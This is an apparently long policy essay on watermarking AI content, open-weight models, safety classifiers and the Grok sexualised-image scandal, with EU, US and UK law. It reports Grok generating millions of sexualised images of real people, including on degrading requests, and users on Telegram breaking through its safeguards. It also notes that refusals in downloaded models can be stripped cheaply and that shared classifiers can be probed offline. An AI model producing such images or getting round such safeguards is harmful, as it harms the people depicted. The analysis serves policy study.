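The argument for regulation starts from a problem that companies find hard to solve alone. A developer that marks its text may lose customers to one that does not, as OpenAI feared and Anthropic's critics threatened. If every company has to mark its text, customers can't avoid the marks by switching between companies that obey. Platforms face a similar problem if labels reduce engagement. The public also benefits most when coverage is high, but a single company bears the full cost of its own marks and can raise coverage only by its own share.

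The evidence from OpenAI supports this argument but also shows its limit, because the company mostly went no further than the law required. Even Anthropic may stop marking worldwide once it can limit the marking to one region. Legislators elsewhere can't count on Europe's rules to cover their own citizens.

Critics reply that the law demands technology that does not exist. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, compared the main methods of watermarking text with the four standards in Article 50 and found that none met them all. Interoperability was the least developed, and Souverain called it "largely untheorised" in the research on text watermarks. The law applies the standards only as far as is technically feasible, and the Code allows companies to restrict weak detectors.

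This criticism is much less persuasive for images than for text, because the best image watermark already survives almost all ordinary edits. The Code requires a watermark only on text of at least 200 tokens, and at 200 tokens the detector in the outside test of Google's published method found only 39% of marked prose. Requiring companies to mark text now still has some value, because future detectors may read today's marks better. The danger is that schools or employers will treat a weak detection result as proof.

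Compliance is also hard for small firms, because a watermark, a detector and a testing programme cost roughly as much to build for a thousand users as for a million. The Code lets a small firm use a third party's tools, or the marks and test results of the company that supplied its model. According to the Commission, about half of the 190 or so organisations that had signed by the end of July were small and recent companies. This shows that the burden is tolerable for many of them, though firms that found it too heavy would not have signed. California avoids the problem by exempting services below a set number of users, but a small service with weak rules can still produce many fakes.

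Privacy concerns affect both the people who check files and the people who make them. The Code's ban on keeping uploads protects people who check sensitive files. California's law restricts what detectors may collect about their users and bars them from revealing personal information found in a file's provenance data. The marks can also help identify whoever made the content. China's label does not contain the user's name, but a provider could match its reference number to an account, and Chinese internet services must verify their users' identities. Someone who makes a satirical picture of an official therefore has good reason to worry about that number. The Code recommends only that metadata include the system, the company and the time, and it discourages details that could identify a person.

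Metadata formats for labeling AI-generated content also differ between countries. A Chinese app can satisfy its regulator with an AIGC field that a Western platform doesn't read, and a Chinese platform may ignore the Content Credentials in a file from OpenAI. This is a minor technical problem, because one file can contain both kinds of metadata and a platform can easily add a reader for each. ByteDance, which runs Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere, has good reason to support both.

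Secret watermarks are much harder to reconcile across borders. If China or California required interoperable watermark detection too, companies would have to decide whether to give foreign operators access to their detectors, which would risk leaks and attacks. A publicly readable signpost would be easier to use across borders because it reveals only where to send the file for checking.

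## Models that anyone can download and run

Europe, China and California place the duty to mark AI-generated content mainly on companies that offer an AI service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model does not need such a company. Anyone with suitable hardware and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can generate text or images without an account or an internet connection.

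### Which safeguards survive a download

When a developer hosts a model, its servers also check requests, mark the output and keep logs. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitoring and bans | On the developer's servers | The developer has no logs and no account to close |
| Classifiers | Beside the model | The user decides whether to run them |
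| Ordinary watermarks | In the software that generates or finishes the output | The user decides whether to add them |
| Signed metadata | In software that holds a private key | The developer can't safely give users the key |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | They remain, but further training can weaken them |
| Trained-in watermark | In the weights | It remains, but further training can weaken it |
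| Missing dangerous knowledge | In the weights | It stays missing unless the user supplies it |

An image model's watermark can be added by separate software or built into the model itself. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), by Rijsbosch and co-authors, describes how Stability AI and Black Forest Labs add invisible watermarks to the output of some of their open models. The companies use an open-source library that can both write and read the watermark. Anyone can therefore check for it, which is an advantage over Google's secret detector, but whoever runs the model controls whether the watermark is added.

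Signed metadata is useful only if the signing key stays secret, and a key stored on a user's own computer can be extracted. Anyone who extracted it could sign false records in the developer's name. The EU's code on marking therefore excuses signatories from keeping the key confidential where the setting makes that impossible, and Bontcheva and colleagues give local deployment as the example.

Refusals are part of a model's learned behaviour, so downloaded copies retain them, but users can remove them fairly easily. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A developer can fix a weakness in a hosted model for every user at once, but it can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded.

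### How far the open models lag

The best open-weight models are months behind closed ones, not years, which makes switching to them after a refusal or a ban more practical. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

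Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model, so any single figure depends partly on when it is measured.

How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the lag on its own general index has averaged four months since January 2026. The lag is longer for cyber capabilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reached its estimate by comparing the best open model with earlier closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar estimate, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a larger lag on those whose questions are private.

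| What the test covers | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months |
| General index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, August 2026 (UK AI Security Institute) | 4–7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 (Lee and Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

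Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may explain the last two rows. If so, the public scores somewhat overstate the open models' abilities. Raschka adds that the leading laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. That matters less for displacement than for a race between laboratories, because a banned user has lost access only to models that were on sale.

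A closed developer's safeguards therefore delay wider access to dangerous capabilities by perhaps half a year. For example, according to the House committee's report, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The delay is useful if software companies use it to repair the flaws that such models find.

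The lag between downloadable models and the best ones barely helps with marking AI-made content. As early as 2025, Rijsbosch and co-authors wrote that people often could not recognise AI-made images, so a forger does not need the best current model.

### How much of the market is open

Open models are now ordinary tools for software developers. In a survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla attributes to poor tooling rather than the models' abilities. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it reported this weakness too.

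Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, looks even more favourable to open-weight models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models by number of tokens had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. But OpenRouter's rankings count only the traffic that passes through it, so they leave out people who type into ChatGPT and businesses that buy directly from Anthropic. They also leave out people who run models themselves, because every request on OpenRouter goes to a hosted copy.

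Download counts are also a poor measure of use. One download can serve a million customers or never be used, and an automated system may download the same file repeatedly. People also modify models and release them under new names.

### Chinese models inside American products

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The inquiry began in April and covered where the models come from, how they are trained and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). It focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

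IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The article also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash could replace most of them almost immediately but estimated that one would take six months.

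Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Spending data are therefore a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models, and a developer with no contract has no customer to monitor. The chairmen concluded that use was already widespread but hard to track.

Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI and sold it under its own name. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, someone who wanted to check text from Composer 2 for a watermark would not have known to ask Moonshot.

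We can't estimate what share of American business relies on Chinese models from these three companies, because the chairmen chose them for already using the models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports that the evidence also came from hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, some of which outsiders can't check. But the company figures are concrete and show that large firms put these models into everyday products.

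The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. They also propose a national effort to build American open models and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models behind a product. The list would help with cases like Composer 2. An American open model might reduce dependence on China but would not change the coverage gap, because Amazon has no more control over a downloaded copy of Ergo than Alibaba has over a downloaded copy of Qwen.

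### Image generators built on someone else's model

Rijsbosch and co-authors studied 50 of the most widely used image generators and found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marks. They sorted the systems into four categories according to how the AI Act treats them.

Many popular image generators are apps built on another company's model. A developer such as Stability AI releases a base model, and someone else may retrain it for a particular style, as happened with the photorealistic model Juggernaut XL. A third company may then build a website or phone app around it. The Wombo Dream app did not say which model it used. A mark identifying an image as AI-generated can be lost at each handover, and the last company may have little reason to restore it because, according to the study, providers often want to let customers make pictures with no sign of AI.

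The 38% figure dates from before the EU's marking duty applied, and the September 2026 test of ten tools was too different to update it. A repeat of the 50-generator count could now include older systems whose grace period ended on 2 December. But it would still cover only popular services, and could not measure how many people run a model privately.

### A watermark trained into the weights

Ordinary text watermarks depend on the software that runs the model, because they change how that software picks each token. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called OpenMark that trains the model itself to prefer certain tokens. Anyone who runs the released model in the normal way then produces watermarked text.

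The training works as follows:

1. A small network reads the ten words before each gap and gives every possible next token a score between −1 and +1.
2. The "teacher" is the original model with these scores added to its preferences, so it chooses high-scoring tokens somewhat more often.
3. The "student", the model that the developer will release, learns to imitate the teacher's choices without the scores.
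4. The training program also adjusts the scoring network towards patterns that the student can learn.
5. The developer releases the student and keeps the scoring network and the original model private.

The fourth step is the main innovation. In earlier methods, the student had to imitate a fixed pattern and learned it only partly, but the detector still tested for the whole pattern. In one comparison, marked text from the teacher had a 0.99 chance of scoring higher than unmarked text, compared with 0.84 for marked text from the student.

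When the scores can change, the easiest solution is to make them all zero, which lets the student match the teacher perfectly but leaves no watermark. The training therefore penalises scores close to zero. It also requires the scores to balance out, so that the model does not favour the same words everywhere. Another part of the training makes the watermark less sensitive to later changes in the weights.

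To check a text, the developer runs it through the scoring network and calculates the average

*z* = (1/*N*) Σ *m*(*xᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of tokens and *m*(*xᵢ*) is the score of the *i*-th token given the words before it. If *z* exceeds a threshold that only 1% of human texts exceed, the text counts as marked. The developer needs neither the user's prompt nor any access to the user's computer.

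Xue and colleagues tested 200-token passages. The table shows the share of marked passages that the detector found for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with the threshold fixed in this way.

| Change to the released model | OpenMark | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| Compression (four tests) | 77–91% | 81–84% |
| Removal of less important weights (four tests) | 84–92% | 78–90% |
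| Merging with the unmarked original | 28% | 14% |
| Short further training on mathematics | 43% | 22% |
| Longer further training on mathematics | 17% | 8% |
| Longer further training on code | 17% | 12% |

OpenMark's mark survives compression well, which matters because people often compress a model to run it on a cheaper machine. An earlier method did better in two of the four compression tests. The merging test is harsher than what a developer would face if it had never released the unmarked original, because users would then have no copy of it to merge with.

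Further training is a much greater problem. People can have ordinary reasons to train a model on mathematics or code, and businesses such as Airbnb routinely customise models. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of human texts and texts from one marked model. If the model were unaltered, a text that the detector didn't flag would have about a 7% chance of being AI-made. After the longer training, that chance would be about 46%, close to the 50% chance without any check. Paraphrasing also weakens detection, and the detector found 32% of the text after another model had rewritten it once.

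An outside test found 39% for Google's SynthID-Text at the same length and false-positive rate, far below OpenMark's 92%, but the two tests used different models and texts. The methods also make different compromises, since SynthID-Text preserves the model's average word choices and OpenMark shifts them. OpenMark made the text somewhat less natural as measured by perplexity, a standard metric, which rose from 3.6 to 4.2 (lower is better). The strongest earlier method raised it to 4.9.

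Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on four tests of reasoning, but it fell by 8.4% in relative terms for an AI agent that had to carry out tasks. Developers who compete on such tasks might refuse to accept that loss.

The method also needs a separate private detector for every model. When Xue and colleagues marked three models independently, each detector flagged 91% to 92% of its own model's text and at most 1.3% of the others'. This helps trace a text to its source. But someone who doesn't know the source has to request access to the detectors for open models as well as closed ones, and each additional detector adds to the risk of a false alarm.

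It is still uncertain whether the technique works on the largest models. The language models in these tests had at most eight billion parameters, while Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion. A bigger obstacle is that no new technique can mark the models people already have, so a forger can keep using an old model indefinitely.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to limit what an open model is able to do. They remove texts relevant to biological weapons from its training data so that it never learns the answers to questions about them, instead of training it to refuse those questions.

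For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or a search tool supplied it.

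Filtering training data is a more durable safeguard than a trained refusal, at least for models of that size. It suits subjects that developers can separate from the rest of what a model needs to learn. Cyber skills are harder to filter out because they overlap with ordinary programming, and filtering can't stop a good image model from making fakes. It also works only if other developers do the same. If one company filters its data and another releases an equally capable model without filtering, a would-be attacker will download the second.

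### How the EU Code's wording softened

The EU's voluntary code nearly included a commitment to build marks into open-weight models. The first draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in December, committed signatories that released such models to encode marks in the weights during training. Other measures committed model developers to mark their models' output and supply a detector before putting a model on the market.

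By March 2026, the open-weight measure had been dropped, and the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) only encouraged developers to add marks at the model level. Its drafting chairs explained that they had made voluntary any elements that went beyond the AI Act. Article 50 of the Act applies to providers of AI systems, and model weights alone are not a system until someone adds an interface or other components.

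The final Code, from June, keeps the weaker wording. It encourages model developers to supply both watermarks and detectors, and it defines "encouraged" as optional and "will" as mandatory. Developers using free and open-source licences only have to tell users in the documentation that leaving metadata marks in place is good practice, while other signatories must prohibit users from removing them. The law firm Slaughter and May calls the treatment of model developers a significant change from the first draft.

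The change shifts work to companies that build services on other firms' models. Cooley's *Second Draft of Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Published* (2026) warned these companies not to assume that the models would come with watermarks. The law still requires them to mark their output, but it does not require this of someone who runs the weights privately.

WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected to this gap before the Code was final. It argued that no duty further down the chain could close it, because informal use of open weights carries no obligation at any point, even for people who spread disinformation deliberately. WITNESS proposed that developers mark models during training, that people who retrain them preserve the marks where feasible, and that websites that distribute models make sure the marks are present.

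The results for OpenMark suggest that the first of these tasks is feasible for small text models and the second is hard, since ordinary retraining erases most of the signal. A distribution website would also need access to each developer's secret detector or to a public one. WITNESS is right about the gap, but the original measure would have closed only part of it. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which release open models, have signed the Code, but Alibaba and DeepSeek have not, and a stricter commitment could have given them another reason not to sign.

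### A ceiling on coverage, or a checkpoint at the host?

Sceptics of developer safeguards argue that open weights limit what any of these safeguards can achieve. In the earlier hypothetical collection, half of the files are AI-made. If 40% of those have no readable mark, a file in which a flawless detector finds no mark still has a 29% chance of being AI-made. Better watermarks on hosted services could not lower that figure if the unmarked AI files came from models that people run themselves. The figure would be 17% if such models made 20% of the AI files, and about 5% if they made 5%.

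Developers are least able to police the people it matters most to stop, because those people can choose models they run themselves. The operators linked to the campaign against Sanae Takaichi had Chinese open models on their own machines. The House report also cites public accounts of a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If such an attacker runs the model privately, DeepSeek can't review its outputs or ban the user.

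Defenders of open models reply that people seldom run them on laptops. The strongest models need expensive hardware. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on a general index, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Many users therefore pay a hosting company to run open models on its machines. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that one such company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March.

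A hosting company is in nearly the same position as a closed developer. It can put a classifier between the user and the model, watermark the output, keep logs and close accounts. If it offers a finished generator to the public in Europe, Article 50 also requires it to mark the output. A cloud company that only rents out machines has less control, because its customers install their own software and it may not know which model they run.

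This argument is good on what hosts could do but weaker on what they actually do, since a host can compete by offering the same model as its rivals with fewer checks. The Fireworks figure counts ordinary business as well as misuse, and most of that business was not a concern. Social networks can still check content later, but they can read only marks that someone has added.

Open models also have benefits that a count of safeguards leaves out. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who use their phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal. Open models also give businesses a cheaper alternative to the largest developers, and they help research on safeguards. Nemecek and colleagues could test Google's text watermark independently only because the method and two suitable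 models were open. Outside researchers cannot run the same tests on the versions deployed in Gemini and Claude.

Both sides could be right about different people. The average user of an open model probably relies on a hosting service, but a determined forger or hacker probably doesn't need one. Three kinds of data would show how much each group matters.

The most useful data would be on the origin of harmful content. Researchers could take a random sample of deepfakes from social networks and try to identify which model made each one and where it ran. If privately run models made 5% of them, marking by hosts and developers would still be very useful, but if the share were half, platforms would need methods that don't depend on marks.

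Researchers could test the other side's claim by sending the same prohibited requests to the same open model at twenty hosting companies, counting the refusals, and checking the permitted output for identifying marks. Hosts could also publish how many accounts they close for misuse, as some developers of closed models do.

Finally, police forces and security firms that examine seized computers could record whether the tools they find in criminal cases ran on a hosting service or on the offender's own machine. Closed developers can't supply this information because their logs don't cover what users do after leaving their services.

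## Grok's sexualised images and the provider with weaker safeguards

Someone whose request is refused by ChatGPT or Gemini can take it to another hosted service that accepts it, without having to run a model at home. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was one such service in early 2026 for people who wanted sexualised pictures of someone they knew. xAI also owned the social network X, where Grok had an account that altered photographs on request and posted the results publicly.

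### Nine days on X

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a new tool for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. SpaceDaily reported that a prompt as short as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes" was enough. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

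Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual:

| | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 posted on 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or 3 million in eleven days |
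| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, in a report of 5 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |

The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters checked some by hand. The Center, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and extrapolated from it to a set of 4.6 million Grok images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

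With a random sample that large, chance could move the 65% by less than one percentage point, so the gap between 41% and 65% must come mainly from what each group counted. The Center included men and children, and it treated underwear and swimwear as sexual. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. Images of these women made up about 43% of the total, close to the newspaper's 41%.

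The number of sexualised images of children is less certain. The Center identified 101 such images in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but some may not meet the legal definition because the Center's definition was broader.

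### What xAI changed

On 8 January, X began letting only paying users generate images through Grok's account, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, it announced that nobody could use the account to make pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could keep making sexual images in private.

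xAI called the episode an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards", according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). X said that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. "Isolated" is hard to square with 1.8 million images in nine days. Vergnolle also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

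Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to reach conclusions. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission followed on 26 January with an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok from their own accounts. Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content in October and has made no finding so far. The EU investigation was also still open in early December.

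### The same prompts on four chatbots

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) provides the best comparison with other services. After X announced its restrictions, nine reporters gave Grok photographs of clothed colleagues and friends and asked for sexualised versions. In some prompts, they stated that the person had not consented or would be humiliated.

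Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first batch, according to TechStory. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that they would use the image to degrade the person. In the second batch, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts. The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the fall could be chance, and xAI did not tell Reuters whether it had changed anything between the batches.

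The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or near-identical request. Even if each received only the 43 prompts of the second batch, refusing all of them makes a true compliance rate above about 7% unlikely. The difference from Grok is far too large to be sampling error.

Reuters' test did not measure how often the four chatbots refused harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused to edit any photograph of a person would have scored perfectly.

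### How a classifier's threshold works

Companies can place classifiers at two points in an image service. A request classifier checks the prompt and any uploaded photograph before the image model runs. An output classifier checks the finished picture before the user receives it. Each returns a score that rises with the estimated chance of a violation, and the company blocks everything above a threshold it chooses.

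Checking the request avoids generating a picture that would be blocked, but users can reword a prompt until it passes. Checking the output depends less on wording, but a classifier that examines only the finished picture can't tell whether the person was dressed in the original. Comparing the two pictures solves that problem but doesn't show whether the person consented. A request to put a woman in a bikini could come from a bully or from a swimwear shop working with a model who agreed to it.

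The scores of abusive and harmless requests therefore overlap, so every threshold blocks some harmless requests and allows some abusive ones. In the invented example below, a service receives a million editing requests a day, 20,000 of them abusive. A lower threshold is stricter.

| Threshold | Abusive requests blocked | Abusive requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14,000 (70%) | 6,000 | 1,960 (0.2%) |
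| 0.7 | 18,000 (90%) | 2,000 | 9,800 (1%) |
| 0.4 | 19,600 (98%) | 400 | 49,000 (5%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 blocks another 1,600 abusive requests but also refuses another 39,200 harmless ones, or about 25 for each extra abusive request blocked. If every request comes from a different person and a tenth of those wrongly refused leave for a rival, the company loses 4,900 legitimate users a day instead of 980.

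Some of the abusive users may leave too. If half of the 1,600 try a rival that blocks only 20% of such requests, 640 of them succeed there. The stricter threshold then prevents 960 abusive images overall, although the company's own statistics show 1,600.

A company that wants to minimise its own losses can work out where to draw the line. Let *p* be the chance that a request with a given score is abusive, *M* the cost to the company of letting an abusive request through, and *R* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which means when

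*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*).

If a missed abusive request costs the company 19 times as much as a wrong refusal, it should block any request with more than a 5% chance of being abusive. If the ratio is only four to one, the cut-off rises to 20%. Most of the harm falls on the person in the picture, who may not be a customer, so a company that counts only its own losses will tend to be too lenient. Fines and lawsuits make missed requests more expensive for the company, which gives it a reason to be stricter. Better classifiers separate abusive requests from legitimate ones more cleanly, so the company makes fewer errors at any cut-off.

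X first responded to the scandal by charging for access to image generation, which did not require a better classifier. Charging reduces the number of abusive images, but it also blocks harmless requests from people who won't pay and still lets through abusive requests from paying users.

### Did users move to Grok, or away from it?

X's head of product said on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images. The timing is consistent with a permissive tool attracting users, but it doesn't show that they came from stricter chatbots. Many may have been regular X users who would never have looked for such a tool elsewhere. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the newspaper that earlier "nudifying" tools never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. If he is right, Grok created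 much of the demand.

Specialised "nudify" apps, which replace a clothed body with a generated naked one, had a large market before the events on X. Euronews (2026) reported more than 705 million total downloads and growth of 118% in 2024. A running total can't show whether downloads fell when Grok became an easy alternative or rose when X restricted it.

Some people stayed and tried to get around the restrictions. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a January report by the news site 404 Media on a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly broke through Grok's safeguards. Others may have switched to Grok's app or website, which would have been the easiest move and would have reduced the number of images on X without reducing the number made.

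None of this evidence shows misusers moving from one company to another. The weakest-provider calculation, in which strict companies' efforts achieve little if misusers all move to a lax one, is therefore still a warning about what could happen. Daily traffic figures for nudify services and rival chatbots, which app stores and web-traffic firms probably have, could test whether misusers move. A jump in nudify traffic just after 8 January, when free users lost access to Grok's image tool on X, would suggest that some did.

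### Free classifiers for everyone

Smaller companies may have weak filters because they cannot afford to build good ones, but several large developers now give safety classifiers away. Meta's Llama Guard models sort content into a fixed list of hazards, including sexual content and child exploitation, and the 2025 version can read images as well as text. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, the company using the model writes its own policy, and the model uses reasoning to judge content against it. The company can change its rules without retraining the model. But gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text, so an image service could use it to check prompts but not pictures.

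OpenAI developed its model with feedback from ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that technology companies and foundations launched in February 2025. ROOST maintains free software for the work a classifier doesn't do, such as applying rules to suspicious activity and passing difficult cases to human reviewers. A start-up that uses these tools avoids paying for years of engineering, but still has to pay for computing and reviewers.

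The New York Times investigation suggests that technical limits did little to prevent X from screening Grok's images. The newspaper used two models to sort more than half a million of them from outside the company. Its article links to Grounding DINO, a freely available model that finds objects in pictures, and to OpenAI's moderation service, which is free for developers. The Times published no error rates, and it had days for the task, whereas a live filter has seconds. Still, xAI builds some of the world's most advanced models and could have run a comparable check before the images were posted.

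Sharing a classifier carries the same risk as publishing a watermark detector, because attackers can experiment on their own copy. A prompt that gets past that copy may then work on every service that uses the classifier unchanged. Companies can reduce this risk by training the classifier further themselves or adding a second, secret filter.

Companies that share a classifier also don't necessarily share a standard. Two companies can run the same model with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9, or give gpt-oss-safeguard opposite policies, and a third can decline to use any of these tools. Free tools help companies that want to filter but lack the means, and xAI's problem in January looks much more like unwillingness to filter.

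### The European ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the penalty for failing to mark AI content.

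*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the bans to the EU's AI Act. They apply to a provider if its system is intended to make such images, as a nudify app is. They also apply if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from a general-purpose system without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second condition could cover a chatbot like Grok.

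A provider's safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The regulation lists suitable measures, including training a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive use. Free classifiers could make this duty harder to escape, because a company would struggle to argue that a filter is unreasonable when its competitors can download one. In the threshold formula, the ban increases *M* for every provider on the European market, whether strict or lax.

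The ban would still miss many of the pictures that caused the scandal. It covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not partial nudity that shows neither. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, so some swimwear edits could qualify, but an ordinary bikini picture of an adult probably would not. Legislators had a reason to keep the ban narrow, since a broader one could catch apps that let customers try on clothes. But a provider could comply with it and still let strangers make bikini pictures of a woman against her will.

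The AI Act also largely doesn't apply to ordinary users, because it exempts purely personal use, including from the duty to label deepfakes. A teenager who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph may be committing a crime under national law, but is probably not breaking the Act.

Small websites in other countries are another weak point. For *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. That total includes search results whose content may have disappeared or never existed, and the researchers found live manipulated images of eight members. They also found 22 members on "gateway" sites, which place links to AI tools on a page named after the politician. Such a site may neither provide nor use an AI system.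 The researchers want the EU to extend the ban to these sites and to the misuse of open-weight models.

Enforcement is also uncertain. In June, one national regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not yet fully settled how national authorities and the European AI Office would divide enforcement between them (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*).

### Laws that act on platforms

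The US Take It Down Act, from May 2025, covers publishing intimate images rather than generating them. It criminalises knowingly publishing such images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

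The Act therefore binds the person who posts an image and the platform that hosts it, but its removal duty does not stop a company from offering the tool that made it. The duty also depends on victims finding the images. At its early January rate, Grok would have posted another 400,000 sexualised images of women during a single 48-hour removal period. Lists of known abuse images would not have helped at first, because each picture was new. The Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so most bikini edits would fall outside it. Reuters noted that its test of Grok produced neither full nudity nor explicit sex acts.

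European and British platform laws place broader duties on X but have similar limits on whom they reach:

| Law | Whom it binds | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Providers of AI systems, and organisations that use them to make banned images | Private users, sites that only link to tools, most bikini edits |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms that host them | Companies that only supply the tool, images that nobody publishes |
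| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines | Stand-alone nudify apps |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms such as X | Many stand-alone chatbots |

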